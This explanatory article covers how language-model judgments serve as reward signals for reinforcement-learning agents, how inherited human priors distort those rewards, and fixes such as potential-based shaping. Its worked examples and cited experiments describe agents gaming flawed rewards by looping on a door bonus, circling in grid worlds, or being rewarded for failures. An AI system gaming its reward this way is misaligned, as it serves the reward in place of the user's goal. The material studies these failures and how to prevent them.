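# Human priors and inherited biases in language-model rewards for agents

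## How a language model's judgments become an agent's reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually changes its behavior to get higher rewards. The agent's designers have to decide where the reward comes from. In a video game, they can use the score. Most tasks have no score, and rewards written by hand often work poorly. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 percent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners designed their rewards by manual trial and error, and 89 percent called the results sub-optimal.

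A large language model offers a way around this because it can read a description of what the agent did and judge whether that was good. But the model learned to judge from human writing, and then from people's ratings of its answers, so its judgments carry preferences and expectations that the user never stated. Each of these is an inherited prior. Many are useful, but some cause a distortion, where the behavior that earns the most reward differs from the behavior that is best for the user.

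### A robot that tidies a room

Suppose the owner of a household robot tells it to tidy the living room. At each moment the room is in some state, for example with a mug on the sofa, books on the floor and the robot by the door. The robot picks an action, such as gripping the mug or rolling forward, and the state changes. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. An episode is one complete attempt at tidying the room, from the first action to a time limit.

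Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards:

maximize E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 received after 100 steps counts for about 0.37 at the start.

That expression doesn't include the word "tidy", so the robot learns about tidiness during training only through the rewards. If the reward is slightly higher when books are in order of height, the robot will learn to sort them by height, whether or not the owner cares.

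### Four ways to get the number

In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) compared four methods and found that preferences between pairs were the most widely applicable. The methods differ in what the language model reads, which strongly affects which priors can enter the reward.

To produce a **direct score**, the language model reads an account of the agent's behavior and grades it. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) built the prompt from four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective (as a description or a few examples), the episode written out in words, and a question asking whether the episode meets the objective. For the robot, the episode might be written as "The robot put the mug in the sink and left the books on the floor." A small hand-written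 program turns the model's answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

A language model can judge an agent's behavior by comparing two captions, which are short texts describing what just happened. Given a prompt and both captions, the model picks the better one or neither. Researchers collect many such labels and use them to fit a separate network, the reward model, which gives a number to any input. The agent then trains on those numbers. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used this method to reward an agent in the dungeon game NetHack.

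In Eureka, the language model reads a description of the task and the simulated environment's source code, then writes a program that computes the reward from variables such as positions and speeds, rather than judging events itself. Ma and colleagues sampled 16 programs at a time and trained a policy on each one that worked. They then gave the model the best program, with a text summary of the training statistics, and asked for improvements. One example, for a robot hand turning an object, adds 0.5 times a term for correct rotation and 0.3 times a term for fingertip distance, then subtracts 0.2 times a penalty on angular velocity. The model's priors affect the reward through its choice of terms and weights. Eureka selects the best program using a separate measure of task success supplied from outside, a safeguard that the other methods lack in their basic form.

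**Embedding similarity.** An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, had one language model read a description of the current state and the available actions and suggest goals. A second model embedded each goal g and the caption c of what the agent then did. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

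similarity(c, g) = E(c)·E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

The agent receives this value if it exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. If the first model suggests several goals, the closest match counts. Du and colleagues drop any goal the agent has already reached in the same episode, so that it doesn't keep repeating one easy success. Priors enter through both the goals that the first model suggests and the outcomes that the second model places near them. For example, the second model may place the caption "put the mug in the bin" too close to the goal "put the mug away".

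In three of these methods, the language model's only information about the environment is text generated by someone else's program. If the captions don't mention that a mug broke, the model won't penalize the agent for breaking it, however good its judgment. Models that accept images can avoid some of this problem, and Klissarov and colleagues used one where the environment supplied pixels instead of text.

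### From a preference rate to a reward

"First", "second" and "neither" are not numbers, so the preference method needs a rule to convert them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assigns each item a score r and assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends on the scores like this:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

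Turning the formula around gives the difference in score that a preference rate implies:

r(A) − r(B) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

Suppose a language model compares the captions "The robot puts the book on the shelf" and "The robot puts the book on the table" 100 times, with the order and the surrounding wording varied, and picks the shelf 73 times. If P is the fraction of comparisons in which it picks the shelf, then P/(1 − P) is 73/27, or about 2.7, and its natural logarithm is about 1. The robot's reward is therefore about one unit higher for the shelf than for the table. If the model picked the shelf 50 percent of the time, the difference would be 0, and at 95 percent it would be about 2.9.

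In practice, the reward model is a neural network trained on all the labels together. Training adjusts the network so that its scores make the whole set of labels as probable as possible, with "neither" counting as half a preference for each caption. The network also scores captions that the language model never compared, so a preference that appears in a few hundred labels can affect the scores of all similar captions.

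Under this formula, the size of a reward difference reflects how consistently the language model picks one side, not how much the choice matters to anyone. If the model picks upright books over flat ones 95 percent of the time, but picks a clear fire exit over a blocked one only 73 percent of the time because the captions describe the exit vaguely, the reward difference for the books is nearly three times the difference for the exit.

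The formula also doesn't set the zero point of the scores, so designers have to choose it separately. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes no preference probability. But it can change the agent's behavior when episodes vary in length. For example, a bonus of 5 on every step rewards the robot for dragging the job out.

### Where a prior can form

A language model is trained in several stages. In the first, pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. In an example from Lambert, a base model asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006 gives the right name, then continues with text about governors, executive orders and plant breeders' rights. The model assigns high probability to whatever usually comes next in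 the kind of text it was trained on.

Kwon and colleagues came across this prior by accident. They gave GPT-3 the payoff tables of famous two-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, without naming the games, and asked which outcomes met a stated objective such as equality. When they scrambled which payoffs belonged to which actions, accuracy fell for most objectives. They suspected the model had seen the standard tables during training.

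The later stages turn the base model into a chat model. Instruction tuning teaches it to answer questions, and preference training then pushes it toward answers that people rate highly. Preference training normally uses its own reward model, which scores the chatbot's replies. The reward model that later trains the agent is fitted with the same Bradley-Terry formula and is easy to confuse with this one, but it scores the agent's actions and learns from the finished chatbot's labels. The agent's reward can therefore inherit whatever the raters liked, including warmth, tidy formatting and the avoidance of harm.

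Preference training adds to the base model's tendencies and seldom erases them, for a reason visible in the mathematics. The training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and its ideal result, in the form that Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write it, is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

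where β sets how strongly the reward counts. If the base model makes "put the toys in a box" ten times as likely as "leave the toys out", then with β at 1 the second answer needs a reward advantage of ln 10, about 2.3, just to draw level.

Experiments indicate that the effects of pretraining persist through later training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the instruction data of two base models and measured 32 cognitive biases. Models that shared a base had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared instruction data. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma rank value-laden words differently even after identical preference training.

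The last place a prior can enter is the prompt, and this prior may be the researcher's own. Klissarov and colleagues asked for the observation showing the most progress toward a goal, and "progress" already favors some behaviors over others. Small changes to a prompt can also have large effects. When Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-3 a single example of what the user wanted and removed the short explanation attached to it, labeling accuracy fell by about 32 percent on average. In the Motif experiments, a prompt reworded to mean nearly the same thing produced an agent that behaved quite differently on one task.

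### What an instruction leaves open

Even a clear instruction can't keep these priors out, because it only rules some outcomes in and others out, while a reward function must give a number to every state the agent can reach. Suppose the living room holds 20 loose objects, and each could plausibly go in five places. That makes about 95 trillion arrangements. "Tidy the room" excludes a great many of them but doesn't rank the rest. It also doesn't specify whether the half-finished jigsaw counts as clutter, whether old newspapers are rubbish, or whether the robot should work quietly while someone sleeps. The owner could add a page of rules and still leave most of this unspecified.

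In a language-model reward, inherited priors supply the missing rankings. This is often what the user wants, since nobody should have to explain that mugs don't belong in the bookcase. But users differ in the preferences they leave unstated. Kwon and colleagues give the example of an agent that negotiates a salary. Given the same instruction, "Negotiate my salary," a working mother fighting for a livable wage may want the agent to be stubborn, while a new hire who hopes for good relations with the company may want it to be flexible.

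They also tested GPT-3 with prompts that named no objective. In the two-player games, it still produced labels, but on average only 19 percent were right, compared with 61 percent when the prompt stated the objective.

The language model fills the gap partly with common sense about objects and tools. It also relies on what people choose to write about, which is a poor guide to how often things happen, and on how sensible an action sounds, even when this robot may not be able to do it. Its judgments also reflect human-like errors, values and tastes in style, a preference for familiar options over equally good unfamiliar ones, and a chat model's caution.

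### Direct and indirect evidence

Claims about inherited priors are based on two kinds of experiment. In indirect experiments, researchers question a language model or reward model and record its answers. The studies by Itzhak and colleagues and by Christian and colleagues were indirect, and no agent learned from the biases they measured. In direct experiments, researchers train an agent on the reward and measure what it does.

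Kwon and colleagues reported both for the same tasks, which shows how far they can come apart:

| Task | Labels that were correct | Accuracy of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game (accept or reject a split of money) | 91% | 90% |
| Two-player matrix games | 61% | 88% |
| Negotiation over books, hats and balls | 90% | 80% |

In the matrix games, the agent was much more accurate than its labels. Several outcomes could satisfy an objective, but the agent needed to find only one, so it mattered little if the grader missed the others.

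Two graders that score about the same on a text-only test can also produce very different agents. For one negotiating style, never making the same proposal twice, a small supervised model labeled episodes about as accurately as GPT-3 did. It answered "no" 96 percent of the time, which was the correct answer for most episodes. An agent can't learn much from a grader that almost never answers "yes," and the agent trained on the small model's labels did far worse than the one trained on GPT-3's.

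Indirect evidence is still useful. It is easy to collect, can cover thousands of cases, and can isolate a single bias, which a trained agent's behavior rarely does. Direct evidence is limited because the agent's behavior also depends on the learning algorithm and on luck. In the same negotiation task, agents trained on the true reward for a competitive style ended more talks in disagreement, which left both sides with nothing and lowered the agents' accuracy. No language model helped produce that reward, so odd behavior is evidence of an inherited prior only when a comparison agent trained on a different reward does not behave the same way.

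## When a built-in preference speeds learning and when it changes the goal

An inherited prior can lead an agent sooner to behavior that the user wanted anyway, or it can make some other behavior pay better. A little algebra separates the two cases. Write the reward at each step as

r = u + p

Here u is what the outcome is worth to the user, including wishes the user never stated, and p is the prior term, meaning whatever else the language model's judgment adds. For a policy π, let U(π) be the expected discounted total of u, and P(π) the expected discounted total of p. Training looks for the policy with the highest U + P, while the user wants the highest U. Call the user's best policy π* (if several tie, take the one that the prior favors). The prior causes a distortion if some worse policy π′ satisfies

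P(π′) − P(π*) > U(π*) − U(π′)

The inequality means that switching to π′ raises the prior's total by more than it lowers the value to the user. This can't happen if the prior gives every policy the same total or only breaks ties between policies the user values equally. The inequality also implies that if the prior's total differs by at most 0.05 between any two policies, the best policy under the reward is at most 0.05 worse for the user than the user's best policy.

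The totals matter here, and they can look very different from the individual payments.

### A door that pays every time it opens

Suppose an agent stands at a closed door. A goal lies four steps beyond it, pays 1 and ends the episode. The language model likes the caption "the door opens", reasonably enough, and each opening pays 0.3. The discount factor is 0.95. If the agent opens the door once and then walks to the goal, it earns

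0.3 + 0.95⁴ × 1 ≈ 1.11

If it opens the door on every second step forever, closing it in between, it earns

0.3 × (1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + …) = 0.3 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 3.08

So the best policy under this reward never reaches the goal. The bonus is less than a third of the goal's value, but the agent can collect it repeatedly. Any bonus above about 0.088 has this effect. Opening the door a second time delays the goal by two steps, which reduces the goal's discounted value by 0.95⁴ − 0.95⁶, or about 0.079, and a bonus of 0.088 received two steps later is also worth about 0.079.

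One remedy, which Klissarov and colleagues used in Motif, is to divide the bonus by a power of the number of times the caption has appeared in the episode. With the cube, the agent receives an eighth of 0.3 for the second opening and a twenty-seventh for the third. Looping forever is now worth about 0.35, while leaving after one opening is still worth 1.11, so the agent leaves. If the designer divides by the plain count instead, the best policy is to open the door three times before going on to the goal.

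Dividing the reward by a count also has a drawback, because some repetition is useful. If a robot has to put 20 toys in a box and every success produces the same caption, the reward for the twentieth toy is 1/8,000 of the reward for the first. Counting also fails when observations rarely repeat exactly. In their 2024 comparison of reward methods, Klissarov and colleagues replaced the count with a different prompt, which showed the language model pairs of sequences and steered it away from preferring repetitive ones. Agents in NetHack then did about as well as with counting, but only when the researchers collected new preferences during training and let the reward depend on recent history.

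The door bonus at least encourages the agent to move toward the goal. If a cautious language model instead gives a bonus b for every step the agent stays in the room, staying forever is worth b / (1 − 0.95), or 20b, and leaving at once is worth 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Staying becomes the best policy when b exceeds 0.041, about 4 percent of the value of the goal. A single penalty for leaving would have to reach 0.81 to keep the agent inside. Dividing the bonus by the cube of the count helps here too, because a bonus of 0.1 then delays the agent by one step instead of keeping it in the room forever.

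### Bonuses that cancel out

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into this problem long before language models. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist earned a reward for riding toward a goal and no penalty for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

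Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of bonus that avoids such loops. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is a guess at how good the state is. Moving from s to s′ then earns the bonus

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a better state and pays when it moves back. To see why this leaves the best policies unchanged, write out the discounted bonuses of the first three steps:

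- step 0: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- step 1: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step 2: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each positive term cancels the negative term on the next line, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the final state has potential zero, or if the episode never ends and γᵀ shrinks to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change where it started, so P(π) is the same for every policy and the inequality for a distortion can never hold, however bad the guesses are.

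For the door, Φ is 0.3 when it is open and 0 when it is closed. Opening it gives a reward of 0.95 × 0.3, or 0.285. Closing it one step later gives −0.3, which is −0.285 after discounting. The two cancel, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly opening and closing the door, and it walks to the goal.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, this guarantee holds for no other bonus that depends only on the action and the states before and after it. They traced well-known bugs in earlier work to bonuses of other forms.

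The bonus helps, even though it doesn't change the totals, because the agent learns about progress immediately instead of first having to reach the goal by chance. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the bonus has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with different Q-values, its estimates of how much total reward will follow each action in each state. The prior acts as a first guess, which experience then corrects.

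### Raw language-model rewards don't have this form

A typical language-model reward scores a caption or state by itself, without subtracting the previous state's score, so the agent can undo its progress without penalty and collect the reward again for repeating it. Reward programs could in principle use potentials, but they usually don't. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that Eureka and a similar system, Text2Reward, fall outside the guarantee, so a bad output from the language model can change which policy is best.

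In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) saw something close to the door loop in a trained agent. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward programs for small grid worlds. In one world, where the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, one program added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5 percent of the time. With their discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.02 on every step would add up to almost 2 over a long episode, while the reward for reaching the goal in these grid worlds is at most 1.

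The programs helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The table gives success rates averaged over ten training runs. For the last column, the language model revised its program after seeing results from short trial runs and warnings about common failures.

| Task | No added reward | Program written in one attempt | Program after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
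| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

The added reward improved performance where an agent without it seldom reached the goal, and reduced performance where such an agent already reached the goal fairly often. Results varied a lot between runs, and a loss after 3,000 episodes does not necessarily mean that the added reward changed which policy was best. It may have made the same best policy harder to find.

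One fix is to keep the language model's preferences but use them as a potential for reward shaping. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) asked a small vision-language model (one that reads images as well as text) which of two images was closer to the goal. They fitted a preference model to the answers, mapped its scores to between 0 and 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, and set the potential to 0 for final states. On simulated robot tasks the agents learned faster, even though a small model's labels are less accurate. Wrong labels in this setup reduce the speed-up but don't change the best policy.

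But the fix needs a separate reward for the task. If the language model is the only source of reward, u drops out of the training signal, the potentials cancel, and every policy earns the same total. A potential can guide an agent toward a goal only if something else specifies that goal. Many people use language-model rewards because they have no other reward, so the guarantee doesn't help them.

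### Why the preferences make a good first guess

A value function gives the expected discounted total of rewards from each state onward. Klissarov and colleagues compared rewards fitted to a language model's preferences with the value functions of agents at different stages of training. The correlation rose as the agents improved and was higher than the correlation for the environment reward. For the word-guessing game Wordle, they programmed a near-optimal player and found that the fitted rewards correlated almost perfectly with its value function.

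A prior that acts as a value function is useful because it already contains the long-run consequences that an agent otherwise has to discover. In a grid world with a key and a locked door, the environment gave a reward only at the goal, while the language-model reward rose when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door. The agent trained on the language-model reward reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps. In the ideal case, where the potential equals the value function of the best policy, the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Klassen notes that the highest total reward achievable from every state is then zero, so any mistake immediately produces a loss.

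The raw reward can be unsafe even when the correlation is high, because the agent receives it for being in good states rather than for reaching them. Suppose the language model estimated the value of every state perfectly, and the agent received that value as its reward on each step. The reward in a state next to the goal would be close to 1. With a discount of 0.95, an agent that waited there forever would collect a total of nearly 20, while an agent that finished would collect about 1 more and then nothing.

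The correlation also depends on the environment matching the language model's prior. When Klissarov and colleagues changed what the colors mean in Wordle, the model's preferences correlated very poorly with the best player's value function. Adding hints about the new rules to the prompt restored the correlation. A sentence or two could correct this mistake about the rules, but if nobody had noticed it, it would have stayed in the reward.

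### Letting the prior fade

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, offer another way to use a guess h(s) at the value of each state. The agent trains on a changed reward and a changed discount factor:

r̃ = r + (1 − λ)·γ·E[h(s′)], with γ̃ = λγ

When λ is 0, the agent looks one step ahead and uses the prior's guess for everything after that. Setting λ to 1 removes the guess and restores the original problem. Training starts with a lower λ and raises it toward 1, so the agent relies on the prior while it has little experience and on that experience later.

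The agent's shortfall from the best policy can be split into regret, which comes from not having solved the changed problem, and bias, which comes from solving the changed problem instead of the real one. A low λ makes the problem easier and reduces the regret, but a bad guess then causes a large bias. Adding a constant to every guess changes neither the regret nor the bias.

Cheng and colleagues compared two guesses at the value function in a small example with ten positions in a row, where the best policy always moves right. One guess was the value function of an agent that moved at random, and the other was that of a shortsighted agent. The random agent earned less from the starting position, but its values followed the same trend as the true ones, and with λ at 0.5 they led to the best policy. The shortsighted agent's values led to a wrong policy at that setting, and the learner recovered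 only as λ approached 1. So a prior from a poor policy may still help if it ranks the states roughly right.

In simulated robot control, this method generally learned faster than standard training. Potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping, which Cheng and colleagues attribute partly to how it changes the scale of the rewards. The guarantee about the best policy does not cover how quickly an agent finds it. Fading also requires a task reward that remains when the prior is gone.

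The prior can also stay out of the reward. Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, had a language model propose a few actions and the agent choose among them using values learned from the environment reward. This cut the number of samples needed by over 90 percent in some tests where the agent learned from recorded data. However, the agent never tries an action that the model doesn't propose.

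### Wrongly rewarded and wrongly ignored events

A language model can reward an event that doesn't serve the user or fail to reward one that does. Because an agent seeks reward, it returns to a wrongly rewarded event more and more often. When a useful event goes unrewarded, the agent has no reason to return to it. This does little harm if other rewards lead the agent past the event. But if the event is a necessary step and no other reward leads to it, the agent may never learn it, as can happen in the survival game Crafter when a pickaxe goal is missing.

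Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the two errors directly in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They started with a reward function that correctly rewarded each subgoal, then deleted some of the rewarded states in one version and added one-time rewards of just 0.1 at some map locations in another. The added rewards reduced the trained agents' performance more. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) had found the same asymmetry by flipping a proportion of the rewards at random.

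Huang and colleagues also trained agents on real embedding-similarity rewards in three games. Agents trained with two of these reward models performed 49 and 41 percent worse than an agent given a simple bonus for novelty, while an agent with no added reward performed 28 percent worse. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game where the agent had to fetch a key, agents received reward even for falling off cliffs. The reward models were older image and video models, and the tasks were deliberately hard, which they say may exaggerate the harm. But newer systems still make both errors, rewarding failure and underrating success. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

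A language model's ranking mistakes can lead to missing rewards or to rewards for the wrong events, depending partly on whether the mistakes are consistent. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024) proves that when a language model ranks two states inconsistently, training pushes their scores toward the same value. Random mistakes therefore tend to result in missing rewards. An inherited prior skews rankings in the same direction each time, so more labels make it clearer in the reward, and it can lead to rewards for the wrong events, which agents then seek out.

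### Testing a trained agent

Nobody can check the inequality for every policy, but a designer can look for its symptoms. Wang and colleagues used an alarm that went off when an agent's average reward was above 0.5 and its success rate was below 20 percent. It caught looping agents but also gave false alarms. In a small rerun with three training runs per setting, switching the alarm off raised success on KeyCorridor from 71 to 100 percent. Early in training, an agent that has learned to fetch the key but not to use it looks much like one that has settled into collecting bonuses.

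A better test is to train a second agent without the prior and score both finished agents on the full reward and the user's objective. If the agent trained with the prior scores higher on the full reward but lower on the user's objective, the extra reward comes from the prior, and more training won't help. If it scores lower on both, it has failed to find the best policy even for its own reward, and the problem is in learning. In the door example, the looping agent scores 3.08 on the full reward and 0 on the user's objective, while the agent that leaves scores 1.11 and 0.81.

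## Common sense as a guide to exploration

An agent with no priors has to learn by trial and error that keys open doors and that spikes hurt. People already know these things, and Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much time this knowledge saves them. They built a small platform game with ladders, spikes, a pink enemy, a key and a door. A player wins by fetching the key and then reaching the door, but the researchers told people only to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys.

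They then redrew the game to hide different kinds of knowledge. The rules and the shortest route stayed the same, and a new group of 120 people played each version.

| Change to the graphics | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects look like plain colored blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Objects have misleading looks (an enemy looks like a coin, the door like an enemy) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
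| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| As above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the real objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of this knowledge hidden at once | 20 | 40 | about 9 times the original |

In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of the 120 players did. But knowing what a key is for mattered less than the more general expectations that anything that stands out is worth visiting and that things that look alike behave alike. With all such visual cues hidden, people moved almost at random, and so many quit that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25.

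To check whether the redrawn versions were simply harder to process visually, Dubey and colleagues made similar changes to a simpler game and trained a reinforcement learning agent on it. Most of the changes made no significant difference to the agent, but it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to its image-processing network, which is built on the assumption that similar images mean similar things. In an unaltered version of the simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent about 4 million.

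The same knowledge can also mislead players. In another small game, with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Letting a language model suggest the goals

Language models learn much of this knowledge from text. The model behind Motif, for instance, preferred captions about opening doors. Du and colleagues used such knowledge in ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), which rewards an agent for reaching goals that a language model suggests. While exploring, the agent received no task reward and trained only on the p in r = u + p, so the experiment tests how far the prior alone leads to useful skills.

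Du and colleagues tested their method mainly in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft. Its 22 achievements form a tree in which, for example, the agent must collect wood to build a crafting table and needs the table to make tools. The original game has 17 actions, including a general "do" that attacks a zombie but eats a plant. Du and colleagues replaced "do" with verb-noun combinations, for 260 actions in all, many of them absurd, such as "drink tree". They also made the game a little easier by strengthening the agent's attacks and reducing the wood needed for a table from two pieces to one.

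Suppose the agent stands next to a tree, with a cow nearby. OpenAI's Codex model receives a list of allowed verbs, a description of what the agent sees and carries, and the question "What do you do?" It might suggest "chop tree" and "attack cow". If the agent then chops the tree, the caption "chop tree" matches the first goal almost perfectly, so the similarity reward is close to 1. When the researchers removed the rule of rewarding each goal only once per episode, the agent learned only to repeat a few easy goals.

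ELLM agents unlocked about 6 achievements per episode. Agents trained with an oracle that rewarded exactly the goals that made sense in the game unlocked 9, and agents rewarded only for novelty unlocked fewer than 3. Like the oracle, one of the novelty methods rewarded each new goal once per episode, but it also rewarded nonsensical goals such as "drink tree". The two methods otherwise worked alike, so the drop from 9 to under 3 is good evidence that common sense matters when most of the available actions are pointless.

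Du and colleagues then used the trained agents to guide new ones. Each new agent learned one of seven tasks from the task's own reward, while an old agent's policy chose half of the exploratory moves that would otherwise have been random. Results varied widely between tasks and runs, but only the ELLM agents helped new agents achieve some success on all seven tasks. In Crafter, continuing to train the old agent on the new task worked badly for every method.

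These results relied on captions taken directly from the game's code. When a captioning model trained partly on human descriptions was used instead, the agents performed worse but still fairly well. The model's captions often led to rewards for things the agent hadn't done, especially when two achievements shared a word such as "wood". The model also missed "chop grass" every time, because people had described the result, collecting a sapling, instead of the action.

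### Bad suggestions and a missing one

Du and colleagues sorted both the suggested goals and the goals that earned rewards into four kinds. They later repeated the audit with a second prompt, which had longer instructions but only one example.

| Kind of goal | Suggested | Rewarded | Suggested, second prompt | Rewarded, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ("chop tree") | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
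| Ignores the context ("mine stone" with no stone nearby) | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Violates common sense ("mine grass") | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Impossible in Crafter ("place lava") | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

The shares change because a goal earns a reward only if the agent achieves it. The agent can never place lava, and it usually can't drink water where there is none. But it can easily "mine" grass, since the program only checks that the agent tried the named action while facing the named object. Dropping the impossible and out-of-context goals would raise the share of goals that violate common sense from 16.4 percent to about 20 percent. The further rise to 32.4 percent means that a nonsensical suggestion was nearly twice as likely as a good one to lead to a reward. A likely reason is that mining grass requires only grass, while many good goals, such as making a sword,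 require materials.

Nonsensical goals did limited harm because the agent could earn each goal's reward only once per episode. With the second prompt, more than half of the rewarded goals violated common sense, yet the agents explored about as well as with the original prompt. So the share of good suggestions is a poor predictor of how well the agent will perform. The original prompt's examples contained six of the ten different good actions that earned rewards, which means the researchers had supplied some of the common sense themselves. But the agents did just as well with the second prompt, which revealed only two actions.

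A more damaging error was that Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine stone. Stone leads to better tools, then iron, and finally diamonds. Du and colleagues warn that an omission like this can permanently prevent an agent from learning a key skill. The problem may not show up in the rewards, because agents sometimes earned the reward for "mine stone" by trying to mine a rock without a pickaxe. The researchers' proposed remedies include adding a reward for novelty, telling the language model what the agent has already achieved, and putting facts about the game into the prompt.

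### Tidying a house

Housekeep is a simulated household in which a robot has to put misplaced objects where they belong. Du and colleagues chose it because common sense should help there, which makes it a favorable test. They used four rooms with five misplaced objects each. They asked text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model, whether each object should go in each possible place. The robot received rewards for picking up objects that were misplaced according to the model's answers and for putting them where the answer was "yes".

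Depending on the room, the model accepted between 50 and 87.5 percent of the correct placements and rejected between 87.6 and 94 percent of the incorrect ones. Each object has only a few correct places, so rejecting a correct placement is a more serious error than accepting an incorrect one. During exploration, the ELLM robots placed more objects correctly than the novelty-seeking robots in three of the four rooms. They did much better in the two rooms where the model had accepted more than 85 percent of the correct placements.

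Some of the model's errors are debatable. It classified a vase on the living-room table as well placed and a pan in the living-room cabinet as misplaced, but the answer key had the opposite for both. The key came from crowd workers, so the model's score depends partly on whose common sense the key reflects.

Du and colleagues' method needs situations that are easy to describe in text. They expect it to help less where there are few goals to choose between, or where human common sense is irrelevant or hard to put into words, as in fine manipulation with a robot hand. *Exploration with Foundation Models*, a 2025 benchmark study, reports a similar problem in Atari games, which vision-language models often seemed to understand but consistently failed to control precisely enough to play. In the road-crossing game Freeway, a conventional agent learned much faster with advice from such a model,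 since the agent handled the movements itself.

### Whether newer models do better

Replacing Codex with a stronger model didn't by itself produce a large gain. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran ELLM with DeepSeek-V3 in Craftax-Classic, a fast reimplementation of Crafter. After 5 million steps, ELLM's score, which combines the success rates on all 22 achievements, was 28.4 percent. A standard learning algorithm without a language model scored 24.8 percent, and results varied enough between runs that the difference may be due to chance. The conditions were also less favorable to ELLM than in the original comparison. The standard agent learned from the game's own rewards, the ordinary "do" action already rules out most nonsensical actions, and the researchers requested new goals only every 200 steps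 to save money.

Qi and colleagues got better results with a different design. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a program that chose and ranked goals, and DeepSeek-V3 listed the actions relevant to each goal. The agent saw the goals and, for part of training, could choose only from the listed actions. The researchers asked for a tool-crafting tree in their prompt for the program, which addresses the kind of gap Codex had left. These agents scored 33.8 percent and began collecting diamonds after about 3.7 million steps, while agents trained with the other methods had found none by 5 million.

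Relying too heavily on the model still hurt performance. An agent that could only choose from the list of relevant actions learned quickly at first but scored only 38.5 percent after 10 million steps. An unrestricted agent scored 40 percent, and an agent whose restriction loosened and tightened during training, then disappeared for the last fifth, scored 43.9 percent.

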